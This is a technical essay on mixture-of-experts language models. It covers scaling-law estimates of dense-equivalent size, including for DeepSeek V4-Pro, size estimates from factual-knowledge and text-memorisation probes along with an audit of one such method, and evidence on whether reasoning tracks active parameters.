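C is the training compute in FLOP. The constant 0.0163 makes the gains level off once only 1–2% of experts are active. The paper doesn't give the bases of its logarithms, but 10 for compute and 2 for granularity reproduce both its headline prediction and its best granularity. The table shows the leverage calculated from the formula for a granularity of 12.

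| Share of active experts | 10^20 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| 10% | 2.9 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| 3.1% | 4.6 | 7.2 | 11.5 |
| 1% | 6.1 | 10.6 | 18.4 |

Only the first column falls within the range of budgets used in the runs. Tian and colleagues fitted the formula to leverages below 6, and it predicted the held-out higher ones well. But those came from the same range of budgets, so the check provides little evidence about the other two columns.

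### One test at a larger scale

To test the formula beyond that range, Tian and colleagues trained Ling-mini-beta, which the conference version of *Towards Greater Leverage* renames MoE-mini. It has 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active parameters, and each token uses 12 of 384 routed experts plus a shared one. They trained it and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same one trillion tokens, and the two finished with nearly the same loss. The dense model has 7.1 times as many active parameters, and the formula predicts a leverage of about 7 at 10^22 FLOP.

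The test supports the formula, but less precisely than the claim of "over 7×" suggests, because that figure compares parameters and efficiency leverage compares compute. Tian and colleagues' compute formula also counts the arithmetic that attention does on stored context, which makes up a larger share of the small model's compute. By that formula, the dense model needs 5.9 times as much compute per token for sequences of 4,096 tokens, and 5.2 times as much for 8,192 (calculated from the published dimensions). For a forecaster who wants a dense equivalent in parameters, 7.1 is still the relevant ratio.

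It is also somewhat unclear which model reached the lower final loss. According to the introduction, Ling-mini-beta did, but according to the detailed results, it nearly matched the dense model, with a gap of about 0.01. Under the loss formula of Abnar and colleagues, a gap of 0.01 at this size corresponds to about a tenth of the dense model's parameters, so the true equivalent could be 5.5 billion parameters instead of 6.1 billion.

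Ling-mini-beta averaged 45.5 on benchmarks and the dense model 44.0, but their scores on individual tests differed much more. Ling-mini-beta scored 51.8 to the dense model's 35.4 on HumanEval-Plus, a programming test, and 35.7 to its 48.0 on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Two models with equal loss can therefore differ by more than ten points on a single test.

DeepSeekMoE, an older model that Tian and colleagues cite, gives a lower ratio, 2.5. It has 16 billion total parameters, of which 2.8 billion are active, and performs about as well as a dense model with 7 billion. The formula also predicts a lower leverage for it, because it activates a much larger share of its weights than Ling-mini-beta does.

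### A dense equivalent for DeepSeek V4-Pro

DeepSeek released V4-Pro on 24 April 2026, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. DeepSeek's model card lists 1.6 trillion total parameters, 49 billion active parameters and more than 32 trillion training tokens. According to the website ApX, the model has 61 layers, token vectors of 7,168 numbers and 384 routed experts of width 3,072. Each token uses 6 of the routed experts and one shared expert.

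These figures are consistent. One expert has 3 × 7,168 × 3,072 weights, or 66 million, so 385 experts in each of 61 layers hold 1.55 trillion. That leaves about 50 billion for attention and everything else. Every layer has experts because DeepSeek replaced the dense layers at the start of the network with expert layers (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). In those first layers, a fixed rule picks the experts based on the token's identity, without a learned router.

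The formula needs only these numbers. Each step below is a calculation from them.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of active experts, A | (6 + 1) / (384 + 1) | 1.8% |
| Granularity, G | 2 × 7,168 / 3,072 | 4.7 |
| Training compute, C | 6 × 49 billion × 32 trillion | 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Exponent, x | 1.900 − 1.23 + 0.260 − 0.082 | 0.848 |
| Efficiency leverage | (0.0182 + 0.0163)^−0.848 | 17.4 |
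| Dense equivalent | 17.4 × 49 billion | about 850 billion |

The formula estimates that V4-Pro is equivalent to a dense model about half its total size. This estimate is least reliable in how it treats training compute, which is far outside the range that Tian and colleagues tested. The share of active experts and the granularity are both within the tested ranges. Their runs stop at 3 × 10^20 FLOP, and Ling-mini-beta used about 5 × 10^21. V4-Pro used about 30,000 times the compute of the largest of those runs and almost 2,000 times that of Ling-mini-beta. The formula assumes that leverage keeps growing at the same rate up to V4-Pro's compute.

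If leverage instead stopped growing at the end of the runs, it would be 5.5 and the dense equivalent would be 270 billion parameters. If it stopped growing at 10^22 FLOP, near the one larger test, leverage would be 8.1 and the dense equivalent would be 400 billion. Llama 3 405B falls within the range of estimates, so we can't tell from this method whether V4-Pro would reach a lower loss than a dense model of that size on the same text.

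The loss formula of Abnar and colleagues gives a second estimate if we solve for the dense model with the same predicted loss on the same tokens. For Ling-mini-beta, the result is 7.4 billion parameters, fairly close to the actual equivalent of 6.1 billion. For V4-Pro, it is about 13 trillion, eight times the model's total size. Both results are calculated from the fitted constants, with the active share as 1 − S. The V4-Pro result is so large because the formula's sparsity term, which doesn't shrink with size, is 0.46 for any dense model but 0.26 for V4-Pro, and a dense model can make up the difference only by being far larger.

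A dense equivalent of 13 trillion parameters is not credible. Both formulas roughly agree with the one test available, at 10^22 FLOP, but they differ by a factor of 15 on a real frontier model, so that agreement is weak evidence for either formula at 10^25 FLOP. For V4-Pro, a forecaster can defend "several hundred billion parameters, perhaps more than a trillion", which is still a wide range but narrower than 49 billion to 1.6 trillion.

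Uncertainty about the training data affects this estimate much less than it affects a prediction of the loss. Doubling the number of training tokens raises V4-Pro's leverage by only 8%, because the equivalent dense model would train on the same tokens.

### Why two parameter counts don't fix a design

A model name such as Qwen3-235B-A22B gives the total and active sizes, and it is tempting to treat the pair as a full description. Liew, Shinzato and Dong (2026), in *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints*, write the two counts as

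N ≈ l × d² × (4 + 3E/g)
N_a ≈ l × d² × (4 + 3k/g)

Here l is the number of layers, d the width of a token's vector, E the number of experts, k the number that run for each token, and g the ratio of d to the width of one expert. Two equations can't determine five unknowns, so many different models share the same two counts.

They trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on a fixed number of tokens and fitted the loss to different combinations of these quantities. Total size alone gave an R² of 0.926 and active size alone 0.641. Adding the ratio of all experts to running experts, E/k, to total size raised R² to 0.983, and using E and k separately raised it only to 0.985. Knowing how many experts there are therefore adds almost nothing once a forecaster knows the total size and how sparse the model is. The fitted law is

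L ∝ N^−0.052 × (E/k)^0.018 × E^0.005

Loss changes slowly with model size, so a one per cent difference in loss corresponds to a difference of about a fifth in parameter count. The table uses this law to convert the effects into total size. The last two rows come from experiments by Liew and colleagues that held both parameter counts approximately constant, and the conversions are calculated rather than measured.

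| Change | Effect on loss | Equivalent change in total size |
|---|---|---|
| Double the total size | −3.5% | 2× |
| Run twice as many experts, same total size | −1.2% | 1.27× |
| Double both E and k, same total size | +0.3% | 0.94× |
| Best instead of worst granularity tried | −0.7% to −1.0% | 1.14× to 1.22× |
| Best instead of worst ratio of width to depth tried | −1.0% to −1.1% | 1.2× to 1.24× |

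A poor choice of expert size or network shape can thus hurt a model as much as losing a sixth of its parameters. That matters to a developer who pays for the training run, but it is a small effect for a forecaster comparing models whose sizes differ by a factor of ten. Liew and colleagues tested small models, and they list the scale of their experiments as their main limitation.

The second row is consistent with the Ling team's finding that leaving more experts idle lowers the loss, because Liew and colleagues hold the total size constant while the Ling team holds the compute per token constant.

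Wan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization*, describe a model by its compute per token as well as its active and total size, because attention uses compute that parameter counts don't reflect. In one comparison, three designs with nearly identical compute per token had between 5.3 and 10 billion total parameters. They varied all three measures together across more than 670 models, with budgets from 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP. Once these measures were fixed, the width of the token's vector had a much smaller effect than changes in the measures themselves.

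They also found that as the budget grew, a wider range of widths had a loss within 0.1% of the best. Larger models may therefore tolerate unusual shapes better, although Wan and colleagues warn that six budgets are a limited basis for extrapolation. Extreme shapes can still raise loss substantially. They point out that in early data on dense models, loss varied by more than 8% across shapes.

Recent designs make parameter counts harder to interpret. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that activates 8 billion parameters per token while it reads a prompt and 16 billion while it writes an answer. It has 552 billion parameters in its main network and another 196 billion in a component called Engram. Its dense equivalent would differ by a factor of two depending on which active size is used, and a forecaster would also have to decide whether to count Engram.

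### How many experts, and how large

At a fixed active size, using more experts per token means making each one smaller. Krajewski and colleagues reported that shrinking the experts kept lowering the loss. Tian and colleagues instead found the optimum described above, and attribute the difference partly to testing smaller experts and tuning training settings for each budget. Liew and colleagues got the lowest loss with g between 4 and 8, which is 8 to 16 in Tian and colleagues' units, so these two groups agree.

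*Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, mainly at Tencent, 2025) recommends fewer, larger experts. The researchers trained 446 models with up to 3.4 billion parameters, varying total size, active size, training tokens, the number of active experts and the proportion of those that are shared. Loss fell and then rose as they increased the number of active experts, and they estimate that the best number is about 7 for typical designs. Ling-mini-beta, built to the Ling team's recommendations, uses 13.

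V4-Pro uses 7 active experts, in line with Zhao and colleagues, but its granularity of 4.7 is well below the Ling team's optimum. By the Ling formula, raising granularity to the optimum would increase its leverage by about 10%, from 17.4 to 19.1. The disagreement about expert size therefore changes the dense equivalent far less than the assumption about training compute, which moved it between 270 and 850 billion parameters.

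The best number may also depend on how evenly the router spreads tokens among the experts. Tian and colleagues found that when the load was poorly balanced, the optimum moved towards larger experts and overall performance got worse. Their optimum may not apply exactly to DeepSeek's models, which use a different balancing method from the standard one they used.

A model should have at least one shared expert, but the exact number matters less. Zhao and colleagues found that models with shared experts clearly outperformed those without, and that the best proportion of shared to active experts was between 13% and 31%, with little change in loss across that range. Tian and colleagues found that the best proportion was about 17% for budgets below 10^20 FLOP and 8% above, and they advise using a single shared expert for large runs. V4-Pro has 7 active experts and one shared expert, a proportion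 of 14%, which is within Zhao's range and follows Tian's advice.

Zhao and colleagues disagree most with the other groups about the active share. Their formula puts the active share that minimises loss at 43% for a model with 20 billion total parameters and 20% for one with a trillion. V4-Pro has 3.1%. One reason for the gap is that they fix the total size and ignore the extra compute that a higher active share requires. When they account for compute, the recommended range drops to between 5% and 9%, which includes DeepSeek-V3 at 5.5% but not V4-Pro. They also extrapolate far beyond their evidence, since the largest model they used to check the formula had 9 billion parameters.

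Including all five factors reduced the average error in predicted loss to 0.006, from 0.015 and 0.018 for two earlier formulas fitted to the same kind of model. That improvement of about 0.01 is roughly as large as the difference in loss between Ling-mini-beta and its dense counterpart.

### Attention against experts

A model's active parameters are divided between attention and experts, and its total size depends heavily on that division because only the experts add idle parameters. In the runs of Wan and colleagues, each token always used 8 of 288 experts plus a shared one, so the ratio of total to active parameters could rise only if experts made up a larger share of the active parameters. Loss was almost flat for ratios between 18 and 25, which correspond to expert shares of 55% to 77% (calculated from their formula). Two such models with the same number of active parameters could therefore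 differ by almost 40% in total size with practically no difference in loss.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts*, argue that the division has to change with scale. They varied the ratio of compute in the expert layers to compute in attention, r, while holding compute per token fixed, and found the ratio with the lowest loss at each budget. Their fitted rule is

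r* = 6.7 × 10^−5 × (1 − S)^−1.23 × C^β, where β = 0.24 × (1 − S)^0.21

S is the share of idle experts. Li and colleagues describe C as training compute in some places and as compute per token in others, but only training compute gives realistic ratios. For a model with 5% of its experts active, the rule gives a ratio of expert compute to attention compute of about 1 at 10^20 FLOP, 1.7 at 10^22 and 3.1 at 10^24 (calculated), so attention's share of the compute falls from half to about a quarter. The best ratio rises faster in less sparse models, which they explain by the larger number of experts that can use the additional compute.

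Li and colleagues call the share of compute given to attention a first-order decision, while Tian and colleagues on the Ling team consider its effect minor, though the two papers share three authors. Their results differ less than their wording does. Tian and colleagues found the lowest loss when attention took 30% to 40% of the compute, with little change between 20% and 50%. The rule from Li and colleagues puts attention at 36% for 10^22 FLOP, in the middle of that range, and stays within the range or very close to its edge from 10^20 to 10^24 FLOP.

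Li and colleagues also add the ratio to a loss formula, which should show how much a bad division raises the loss. But the constants they print can't be right, because they include a minimum loss of 13.7, and a model that guessed at random among 100,000 tokens would have a loss of only 11.5. Until someone corrects them, the best evidence on the size of the effect is the Ling team's flat band, which suggests that a forecaster loses little accuracy by ignoring the division in any model with a conventional design.

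## Does total size predict what a model knows?

Loss averages over everything a model has to predict, from spelling to physics. An MoE model's idle weights should matter most for factual knowledge, because a model can't derive a fact like the founding year of a small museum from general principles. It has to store the fact during training, which takes up weights.

### Why facts take up weights

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) puts this argument in terms of information. (Li, of Pine AI, is not the Li of "Li and colleagues" in the previous section.) A founding year between 1500 and 2025 is one of about 500 possibilities, so recording it takes about 9 bits, and no improvement in architecture or training can reduce that.

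Li cites two estimates of how much information a parameter can store. Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2025) trained models on made-up facts and estimated about 2 bits per parameter, or about 1.4 for MoE models. Using a different method, Morris and colleagues (2025) estimated about 3.6 for GPT-style models. At 2 bits each, the 671 billion parameters of DeepSeek-V3 could store at most 1.3 trillion bits, and the 37 billion used for any one token could store at most 74 billion (calculated).

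Which limit applies depends on where the model stores its facts. Earlier research that Li cites locates them mainly in the feed-forward layers, which work like a lookup table. A pattern in the token's vector selects an entry, and the layer adds the associated information. In an MoE model the experts hold this table, and the entries in experts that are idle for one token can still be used for a question on another subject. Capacity for facts should therefore follow total size.

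Capacity only sets an upper limit on what a model knows, because a fact must also appear often enough in the training text for the model to learn it. Li found that models could name well-known institutions and places 73% of the time but gave the founding year only 47% of the time, probably because few texts that mention a place also mention when it was founded. Larger models know rarer facts. Kandpal and colleagues (2023) had already found this in the BLOOM family of models, where accuracy on rare facts rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size (R² = 0.98).

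### A test made of obscure facts

Li built a test to measure this across developers. It has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200, from well-known to very obscure. Examples include the capital of Norway in the first tier, the year Eliot, Maine, was founded in the fifth, and the country where the mountain Tadekho Hill is located in the seventh. GPT-5 wrote 401 questions, mostly easy ones, and 557 come from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Another 345 require a computer scientist's research field and one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with them, so guessing the field isn't enough for full marks. The remaining 97 are manual or supplementary additions.

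Six reference models, from Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, determine the tiers. Each question goes into the tier of the smallest reference model that answers it correctly, and the seventh tier holds the questions that none of them can answer. Li dropped about 15% of the candidate questions because a smaller reference model got them right and a larger one got them wrong.

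A model's score is the average of its accuracy on the seven tiers. In the revised version of the paper, the line fitted to 93 open-weight models with between 0.135 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters is

A = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀ N

A is the score as a fraction and N is the total number of parameters in billions. Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points, and R² is 0.91. The published fit and its error range imply that a model with a trillion parameters should score about 72%, and that about nine in ten such models should score within 8 points of that. Four versions of Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, scored between 69% and 74%.

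Li mainly uses the line in reverse, to estimate size from a score. DeepSeek-V3 scored 68.8%, which corresponds to about 640 billion parameters, close to its actual 671 billion. When each model's size is estimated from a line fitted to the others, the median error is a factor of 1.48, and 72% of the estimates are within a factor of two. A five-point difference in score changes the estimated size by a factor of two.

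The line's R² overstates the evidence that size predicts knowledge, partly because the test's design makes a straight line likely. The five open reference models have between 0.5 billion and a trillion parameters. If each of them knew exactly its own tier and the easier ones, their scores would rise from one seventh to five sevenths, or 17 points per tenfold increase in size (calculated). The fitted slope of 16 points is therefore mostly a result of how the questions were sorted. The stronger evidence is that models from other families, which were not used to sort the questions, also fall close to the line.

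Li left models out of the fit if they refused too many questions or if post-training seemed to have damaged them. This excluded around seven of the about 100 open models of known size in the results. In the first version, 89 selected models gave an R² of 0.92, but a broader set of 96 gave only 0.76, probably because it included the outliers.

Some estimates are far off. MiniMax-M1 has 456 billion parameters, but its score corresponds to 16 billion on the line. DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 77% with reasoning on and 60% with it off, which correspond to 2.2 trillion and 181 billion parameters for the same weights. That gap is much larger than usual. Across 27 pairs of models, Li found that reasoning added about 2 points on average, mainly on questions of medium difficulty. This fits the idea that reasoning helps a model retrieve facts but can't supply ones it never stored.

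### The audit

The first version of the paper, from April 2026, drew attention mainly for its estimates of closed models, including 9.7 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Two outside researchers re-ran the analysis with the published code and found two problems.

The first was in the scoring. That version gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, so a model that guesses a lot can get a negative score on a hard tier. Gemma 3 4B, for example, answered 6% of the fifth tier correctly and 90% incorrectly, so it scored −84%. According to the paper, negative tier scores were kept, but the code raised them to zero. This raised small models' scores most, since they guess wrong more often, and so it made the line flatter. On a flatter line, a given high score corresponds to a much larger model.

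The second problem was that 131 of the 1,400 questions were ambiguous or wrong, according to the auditors. About two thirds of these asked about a researcher who shares a name with another well-cited researcher. Most of the flagged questions were in the harder tiers, which separate the largest models from one another.

Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, with a 90% interval from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. The auditors took the size of the change as evidence that the method's estimates depend too much on scoring choices, and did not present 1.5 trillion as the true size. Their scoring matched the paper's description but fitted the open models less well, with an R² of about 0.8.

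In a public reply, Li accepted the criticism and reported that a dozen combinations of penalty, floor and calibration set gave sizes for GPT-5.5 between 1.9 and 10.4 trillion parameters. Li wrote that no single figure could be honest given that spread, and that the method couldn't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. Li also said that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, with no outside review.

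The revised version drops the penalty, so no tier score can be negative and the floor makes no difference. Li also repaired or replaced faulty questions. The July 2026 copy still has many of the April figures in its abstract and main text, with the new ones mostly in the conclusion and appendices.

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Score for a wrong answer | −1 | 0 |
| Open models in the fit | 89 | 93 |
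| Points gained per tenfold increase in size | 14.7 | 15.9 |
| R², all models | 0.917 | 0.910 |
| Median fold error in size | 1.59× | 1.48× |
| R² for MoE models, total parameters | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| R² for MoE models, active parameters | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Estimated size of GPT-5.5 | 9.7 trillion | 4.7 trillion |

The revised estimate for GPT-5.5 has a 90% interval from about 1.5 to 15 trillion parameters (calculated from the published factor of 3.2). That interval may be too narrow, because the largest open model in the fit has 1.6 trillion parameters and nobody has checked the line beyond that size.

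Refusals also complicate size estimates for closed models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. On the revised line, those scores correspond to 1.1 trillion and 49 billion parameters (calculated). Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions in the fifth tier and 3.7 Sonnet only 15%, so the newer model may know just as much but be more reluctant to answer. Penalising wrong answers favours cautious models, but it also changes the estimates for all the others. Raising the penalty from zero to two points increases the estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 from 0.5 to 1.5 trillion parameters and lowers the one for GPT-4.1 from 2.2 to 1.3 trillion.

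A forecaster who starts from a published specification already knows the model's size and doesn't need these estimates. For them, the audit matters mainly as a test of whether score is related to size, and the relation is clear under every version of the scoring.

### Total against active size

Among the 41 MoE models in the revised fit, total parameters predict the score with an R² of 0.67 and active parameters with an R² of 0.41. The auditors pointed out that the sample partly explains this difference. Most of the models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, while their total sizes range from 26 billion to 1.6 trillion. The narrow range of active sizes lowers R² even if active size matters.

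The auditors preferred to compare fold errors. In the first version, the median fold error was 1.69× for estimating active size from the score and 1.49× for estimating total size, so the two look almost equally good.

But fold error is biased the other way, because a quantity that barely varies is easy to guess. If active sizes were spread evenly between 10 and 40 billion on a logarithmic scale, always guessing 20 billion, whatever the test score, would give a median error of about 1.4× (calculated). An error of 1.69× therefore suggests that the score carries almost no information about active size. Total size varies by a factor of 60, so an error of 1.49× is much harder to achieve.

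Total size has a modest advantage over active size for forecasting, because its predicted scores are closer to the actual ones. The typical error is about 1.3 times as large with active size as with total size (calculated from the R² values of the two fits, which use the same models and scores).

The advantage of total size is much larger when dense models are included. By Li's separate fits, an MoE model with 37 billion active parameters should score about 68% and a dense model with 37 billion parameters about 48% (calculated), so no single line based on active size can fit both kinds of model. With total size, the two fits are only 2 to 4 points apart, with MoE models slightly ahead. If MoE models store fewer bits per weight, as Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated, they should instead be slightly behind. The gap is small enough that differences in training data or post-training could explain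 it.

Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models are useful to compare because they include both dense and MoE models from the same generation. The scores are from the revised results, all with reasoning on, and the active sizes are from the model names.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B (dense) | 9B | 9B | 44.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B (dense) | 27B | 27B | 51.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35B | 3B | 54.8% |
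| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122B | 10B | 61.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397B | 17B | 64.7% |

The scores rise with total size in every row and don't follow active size. The 122B model uses about as many parameters per token as the dense 9B model but scores 17 points higher. The 35B model outscores the dense 27B model while using a ninth as many parameters per token. Five models are a small sample, and the gains at the top are smaller than the overall line predicts. Going from 35 to 397 billion total parameters should add 17 points but added 10. Still, the comparison removes most of the differences between developers that affect the larger sample.

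The same pattern appears in individual tiers. Gemma 3 27B, a dense model, and DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, both answer at least 98% of the questions in the two easiest tiers correctly. Gemma answers 36% in the fourth tier and 15% in the fifth, while DeepSeek-V3 answers 89% and 64%. A forecast based only on active size would predict a small difference between these models, which would be right for common knowledge but wrong for the fourth and fifth tiers.

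### Newer models of the same size don't know more

Scores on many benchmarks rise over time even when model size stays the same. If that were also true of factual knowledge, a line fitted to older models would underestimate new ones. To check, Li added release date to the fit for 96 open models released between September 2023 and April 2026.

Li compared the result with the densing law, a claimed trend in which the number of parameters needed for a given level of capability halves every three and a half months. In this fit, doubling a model's size adds about 4 points, so the densing law predicts a gain of 1.2 points per month at a fixed size. Li found a change of −0.1 points per month, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to +0.1, which includes zero and is far below the predicted gain.

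This result held up best in the audit. The auditors repeated the fit with separate adjustments for each developer and each model family, without reasoning variants, without the open reference models, and with and without the floor on tier scores. The change stayed within 0.4 points per month of zero in every case. Under the revised scoring, the change is +0.09 points per month, or about one point a year.

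Scores on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from OpenAI, give some further support. At a fixed model size, they rose by 0.03 points per month, although Li had only ten open models with published scores. In the same kind of fit, scores on GPQA Diamond, which depends more on reasoning, rose by about 2 points per month.

Limited storage keeps knowledge from improving indefinitely at a fixed size, but it doesn't explain why there has been no improvement at all, since models could have used their capacity poorly in 2023 and better by 2026. The relation also may not last, because developers don't have to fill the weights with obscure facts. If they train more on synthetic text or reasoning exercises, future models may store fewer facts than their size allows. For now, a forecaster can apply a line fitted to older models to a new one without correcting for its release date, which is not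 true of most other benchmarks.

### Measuring memory with famous books

A second study, *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, May 2026), measures memory by testing how well models complete fragments of 37 famous texts, including *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution. This avoids most of the problems with ambiguous answers to factual questions. Almost every developer's training data includes these texts, so differences in recall should mostly reflect how much a model can store.

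For each text, Nikolić sampled 100 fragments at each of six lengths, from 4 to 24 tokens, and asked the model for the next word. Nikolić tried each fragment in five differently worded prompts and counted it as correct if any of them produced the right word. The models also completed fragments of four obscure recent works, to measure how well they guess words in texts they haven't memorised. This gave each model 444 accuracy figures, half of them raw and half with the accuracy on the obscure works subtracted.

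Nikolić then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the direction along which the models differ most, to reduce these figures to a single index, z. The fitted relation between index and size is

N = 41.2 × e^(0.62 z)

with N again in billions of parameters. It has an R² of 0.95 on 19 dense models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. When each model was left out in turn, every estimate was within a factor of two of the true size. The method assumes that size is the main reason why models differ in recall. If they differed more in how long they had trained, the index would measure that instead.

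Nikolić calibrated the relation only on dense models and used it to set lower limits on the total size of MoE models, arguing that a model that uses only part of its weights for each prediction can't recall more than a dense model of the same total size. Each lower limit is the larger of two values, half the size that the formula gives and the size of the largest dense model that the MoE model clearly outperforms in a direct statistical comparison. The table shows six of the 16 MoE models tested.

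| Model | Total parameters | Size from the dense formula | Lower bound | Bound as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM-2 8x22B | 176B | 302B | 151B | 86% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 670B | 434B | 405B | 60% |
| Qwen3-235B | 235B | 90B | 104B | 44% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,000B | 667B | 405B | 40% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397B | 156B | 111B | 28% |
| MiMo-V2-Pro | 1,000B | 198B | 111B | 11% |

The bounds range from 11% to 86% of the true total, and Nikolić found no way to predict where in that range a given model would fall. This is partly because the largest dense models in the comparison have 405 billion parameters, so the direct comparison can't show that any model is larger than that.

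Nikolić reports that all 16 bounds are valid, but the highest one, for WizardLM-2 8x22B, probably isn't. The 176 billion parameters listed for that model are 8 times 22 billion. It is a fine-tuned Mixtral 8x22B, which has 141 billion parameters because its experts share the attention layers. The bound of 151 billion is therefore about 7% above the true size. Without that model, the range is 11% to 60%.

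The sizes from the dense formula are more useful for forecasting than the bounds, because they are in effect measured dense equivalents for recall. The median MoE model's dense equivalent is about 43% of its total size (calculated from the 16 results). Wherever a model's name states its active size, the dense equivalent is well above it. Qwen3-235B has 22 billion active parameters but recalls famous texts about as well as a dense model with 90 billion. Qwen3.5-397B has 17 billion active parameters and recalls them about as well as a dense model with 156 billion.

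Li's results instead put MoE models roughly level with dense models of the same total size. One possible explanation is that predicting the next word of a book also depends on general language skill, which may follow compute per token more closely than factual recall does. Another is that the dense models in the two studies differ. The largest dense models in both are Hermes 3 and Hermes 4, fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 405B. Nikolić's formula estimates their size to within a factor of two, but Li's line gives 22 and 58 billion parameters. Their weights evidently retain the famous texts, so their low factual scores probably result more from fine-tuning than from a lack of capacity.

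The two methods also disagree about closed models. Nikolić's dense formula gives 122 billion parameters for GPT-4.1 and 572 billion for Claude Sonnet 4, with lower bounds of 111 and 405 billion. Li's line reverses their order, with 2.2 trillion for GPT-4.1 and 49 billion for Claude Sonnet 4 (the second figure is calculated from its score). Frequent refusals explain the low figure for Sonnet 4, but the estimates for GPT-4.1 differ by a factor of 18. OpenAI has not published the model's size, so we don't know which estimate is closer.

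## Does compute per token predict how well a model reasons?

Total size predicts how many facts a model knows because facts take up weights. No weight holds the answer to a new maths problem, so the model has to work it out. Each token passes through only the active weights, so reasoning might depend on compute per token, and therefore on the number of active parameters. If it did, a forecaster would use total parameters for tests of knowledge and active parameters for tests of reasoning. DeepSeek V4-Pro would then reason as well as a dense model with 49 billion parameters.

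### A proof about paths in a graph

*Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for this view, starting with a proof. Its reasoning problem uses a graph, a set of points with lines between some of them. The model reads a list of the lines and has to decide whether a path of exactly two steps leads from a given start to a given end.

Jelassi and colleagues proved that a single-layer transformer can solve the problem only if its width grows almost in proportion to the number of points, however many experts it has. A dense transformer as wide as the number of points can solve it. In a single-layer model, only attention combines information about different lines, and it has to fit the result into one token's vector. The experts see only that vector, so they can't recover information that it is too narrow to hold.

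The number of weights in a layer grows with the square of its width, so an MoE model with K experts has 1/√K the width of a dense model of the same total size, or 1/8 for 64 experts. With enough experts, the MoE model fails a problem that the dense model solves.

The proof shows that an MoE model can memorise data with fewer active parameters than a dense model. To memorise arbitrary labels for n random inputs, a dense model needs about n parameters, while an MoE model of width m needs only about √(n × m) active ones. For a million inputs and a width of 1,000, that is about 32,000 active parameters instead of a million (calculated, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors). The MoE model needs fewer because its router sends each input to the expert that stores its label, and the other experts are not used.

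The proof only indirectly supports the idea that reasoning depends on compute per token, because it establishes a limit on width. A dense model with an equally narrow vector would fail too. Real models also have dozens of layers and can write down intermediate steps, so they don't have to gather everything in one pass.

### Phone books, shortest paths and maths tests

Jelassi and colleagues then trained small models on both kinds of task. In the memory task, models learned phone books of up to 3 million made-up names and numbers. A model's capacity was the largest book it could recall with over 90% accuracy. Capacity rose with total parameters, even when only 2 of 64 experts ran. One MoE model with 42 million active parameters beat a dense model with ten times as many. In the reasoning task, models trained on a million random graphs and then wrote out the shortest path between two points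 in new graphs. Accuracy rose with active parameters, and adding experts helped little.

Language models trained on about 65 billion tokens of general text or mathematics showed a similar split. MoE models matched dense models of the same total size on five tests of world knowledge but did worse on nine commonsense tests and five maths tests.

Comparing models of equal total size puts MoE models at a disadvantage. At 64 experts, a dense model of the same total size uses roughly 20 times as much compute per token (calculated from the dimensions), so we would expect it to reason better. Scaling laws predict loss, so a forecaster needs to know whether an MoE model reasons better or worse than a dense model with the same loss. Jelassi and colleagues also compared models at equal loss on held-out text. MoE and dense models scored about the same on the commonsense and maths tests, and MoE models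 scored higher on knowledge. Since an MoE model reaches a given loss with fewer active parameters, these MoE models reasoned about as well as dense models that used more compute per token, which is evidence against the idea that active size alone determines reasoning.

They also compared accuracy on maths problems from the training data with accuracy on new ones. Above 159 million parameters, the gap was larger for MoE models than for dense ones, although every model had trained on those problems only once. MoE models may therefore rely more on memorisation, even in maths.

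### Sparse and dense models with the same loss

Abnar and colleagues ran a similar comparison on the kind of models they used to fit their loss formula. They gave each model a few worked examples, then questions from 14 benchmarks. In language understanding and world knowledge, a model's error rate tracked its training loss at every level of sparsity. In commonsense reasoning, this relationship varied more between benchmarks.

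The exception was reading comprehension tests, where sparser models did slightly worse at equal loss. Stored facts help little on these tests because the answers are in the passage the model is given. If a sparse model knows more facts than a dense one but has the same average loss, it must be worse at predicting some other text, possibly including text that depends on close reading.

Abnar and colleagues suspect that the sparser models did worse because they use less compute per token, but they say this needs further analysis. They also think the gap may shrink with larger training budgets, because the best active size grows with the budget. The gap was small and appeared in tests of reading rather than mathematics, so it supports the hypothesis only weakly.

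### When extra experts start to hurt

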